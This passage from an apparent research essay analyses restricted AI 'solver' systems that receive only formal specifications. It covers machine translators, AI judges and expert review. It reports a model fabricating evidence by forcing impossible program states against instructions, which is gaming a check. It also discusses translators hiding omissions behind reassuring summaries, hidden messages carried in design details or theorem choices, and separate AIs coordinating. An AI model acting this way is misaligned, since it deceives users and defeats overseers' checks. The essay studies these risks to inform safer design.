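AI judges could reduce the reading further by passing only suspicious specifications to experts. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 specifications are unfaithful and that a judge gets one in ten wrong, whether they are faithful or not. It would flag nine of the unfaithful specifications and 99 of the faithful ones, so experts would read 108 instead of 1,000 and could cover more than six million a year. But only 8 per cent of the flagged specifications would be unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues use this calculation to explain why judges look worse as translators improve. Experts who see so many false alarms may start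 to approve specifications too readily, as the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did. The judge may also miss more than one in ten of the translator's errors, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

Better presentation could make specifications easier to read. Shahar Maoz told the Dagstuhl seminar about an experiment in which 181 people read logical formulas. Removing negations and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that helped most. He and a colleague then wrote a program that rewrites formulas in this way, and a second experiment, with 57 people, gave strong evidence that the rewriting helps.

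### What a translator does to the safety case

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep models of humans out of the powerful system, but translating ordinary English into formal specifications requires such a model. It is unclear how much protection remains when the translator and the solver are separate systems.

Much of the safety benefit of restricting the AI could remain when a machine writes the specifications. The solver still receives only formal statements and has no model of the people who will judge its work. The translator, which writes those statements, never has to solve anything difficult, so it could be a familiar system that people have used for years. Everything that passes between the two is a short formal text that people can store, inspect and compare with other translations. A fixed program could also replace revealing names such as `PatientDose` with meaningless ones before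 the solver receives them.

In this arrangement, a translator's mistake is also less dangerous than a solver that aims to deceive. Suppose a nurse asks for a drug pump that never exceeds the prescribed dose, and the translator limits each injection but not the daily total. The solver might return a pump that gives too many injections, because such a design is easier to find, but it would have no reason to prefer a fault that the nurse would overlook.

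The translator could have a reason to mislead the user, which is the main argument that separation only moves the need for trust from the solver to the translator. A translator that understood nurses could choose the omission this nurse was least likely to notice and describe the specification in words that hid it. The solver's proof would still be valid, and it would make the result look safer than it was. Developers could cause this unintentionally by training the translator on whether users approved its English summaries, which would reward reassuring ones. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep this pressure away from the solver.

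There is some evidence that language models fake success when a task rewards it. Cheng and colleagues also ran Specula with a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In six of 39 cases where a suspected bug was not real, it forced the running program into an impossible state to make the bug appear, though its instructions forbade this. Claude Opus 4.8 did not do this. The experiment shows a model producing false evidence to pass a check, though not trying to deceive a person.

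It also looks doubtful that a weak model could translate well enough. The best translators that Zhang and colleagues tested were two of the most capable general models available. Two models specialised in Lean proofs, which might have seemed safer, produced translations judged faithful for only about 5 or 6 per cent of the statements. In the comparison on five systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Opus 4.8, ten with Sonnet 4.6 and none with the still weaker Haiku 4.5. If good translation needs a highly capable general model, people would have to manage that model's risks as well as the solver's.

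Information can also pass both ways between the translator and the solver. A single specification reveals little about its author, but a solver trained on millions of them could learn what people build and what they fear. A translator that explains the solver's designs to users also has to read the solver's output, and a design with many arbitrary details has plenty of room for a hidden message. Bob, the sceptic in the provability-oracle dialogue, believes that separate AIs could coordinate even without an agreed plan. It would be safer to send the program directly to the machine that will run it, and to describe it to the user only by the specification it satisfies.

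Whether separation works therefore depends heavily on who reads the formal text. If a competent person checks the specification, the translator only drafts it, and most of the original protection remains. Without that check, the translator determines both what the solver builds and what the user believes about it. A second translator from another developer would help with random errors, but less with errors that both share. Removing the human reader accounts for the largest increase in output in the table above and for most of the loss of safety.

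A fixed translation program, like the one for Amazon's access policies, avoids this problem. Developers could extend the idea to a small set of English sentence patterns, each with one exact meaning, which a program could translate by rule. Users would have to learn these patterns instead of phrasing things naturally, but they could probably learn them much faster than Lean.

### Problems chosen by machines

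Translation doesn't help people who have no request to translate, as in Bob's field, but a machine could in principle supply the problems too.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The release is not a clear example of a machine writing the specifications, because the model did not choose its own subjects. It was responding to roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model may have had some freedom in where it took a problem, since the manuscripts form 372 families, some of which include further consequences of the main result. OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds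 of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how much work went into wording them.

The release shows how an unrestricted interface changes the order of work. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have been adding about 1,200 open problems a year, so at that rate they would need more than three years to write 4,000. OpenAI could pose its problems first and leave the Lean versions until later. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version, and that the day after publication OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A formal proof would have exposed the sign error, but it would not guarantee that the theorem matched the manuscript. Qiu and colleagues point to one manuscript about two-dimensional shapes whose Lean version leaves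 out the requirement of two dimensions, an omission recorded in its documentation.

If a restricted system chose its own problems, it could send its users much more information, which is why Bob refused to let the oracle suggest theorems. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. Choosing one theorem from a list of a million carries about 20 bits, and a thousand such choices carry 20,000, enough for about 2,500 characters of ordinary text. A system that can write its own statements could send far more. Even if all its proofs were correct, it could influence people by choosing which truths they saw.

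Users could narrow the channel by not letting the system choose the problems. A fixed program could list candidate theorems, as in the Equational Theories Project, and a lottery could decide which ones the solver attempts. This would give the solver plenty of problems, but most of the results would interest nobody. Picking out the interesting ones requires some knowledge of what people care about, which restricted systems are built to lack. A translator could make the selection without giving the solver a new channel, but it would then influence what people worked on as well as how the solver interpreted their requests. People could also choose from a list of suggestions themselves. This would take much less time than writing the problems, but someone would still have to read each formal statement before relying on the answer.
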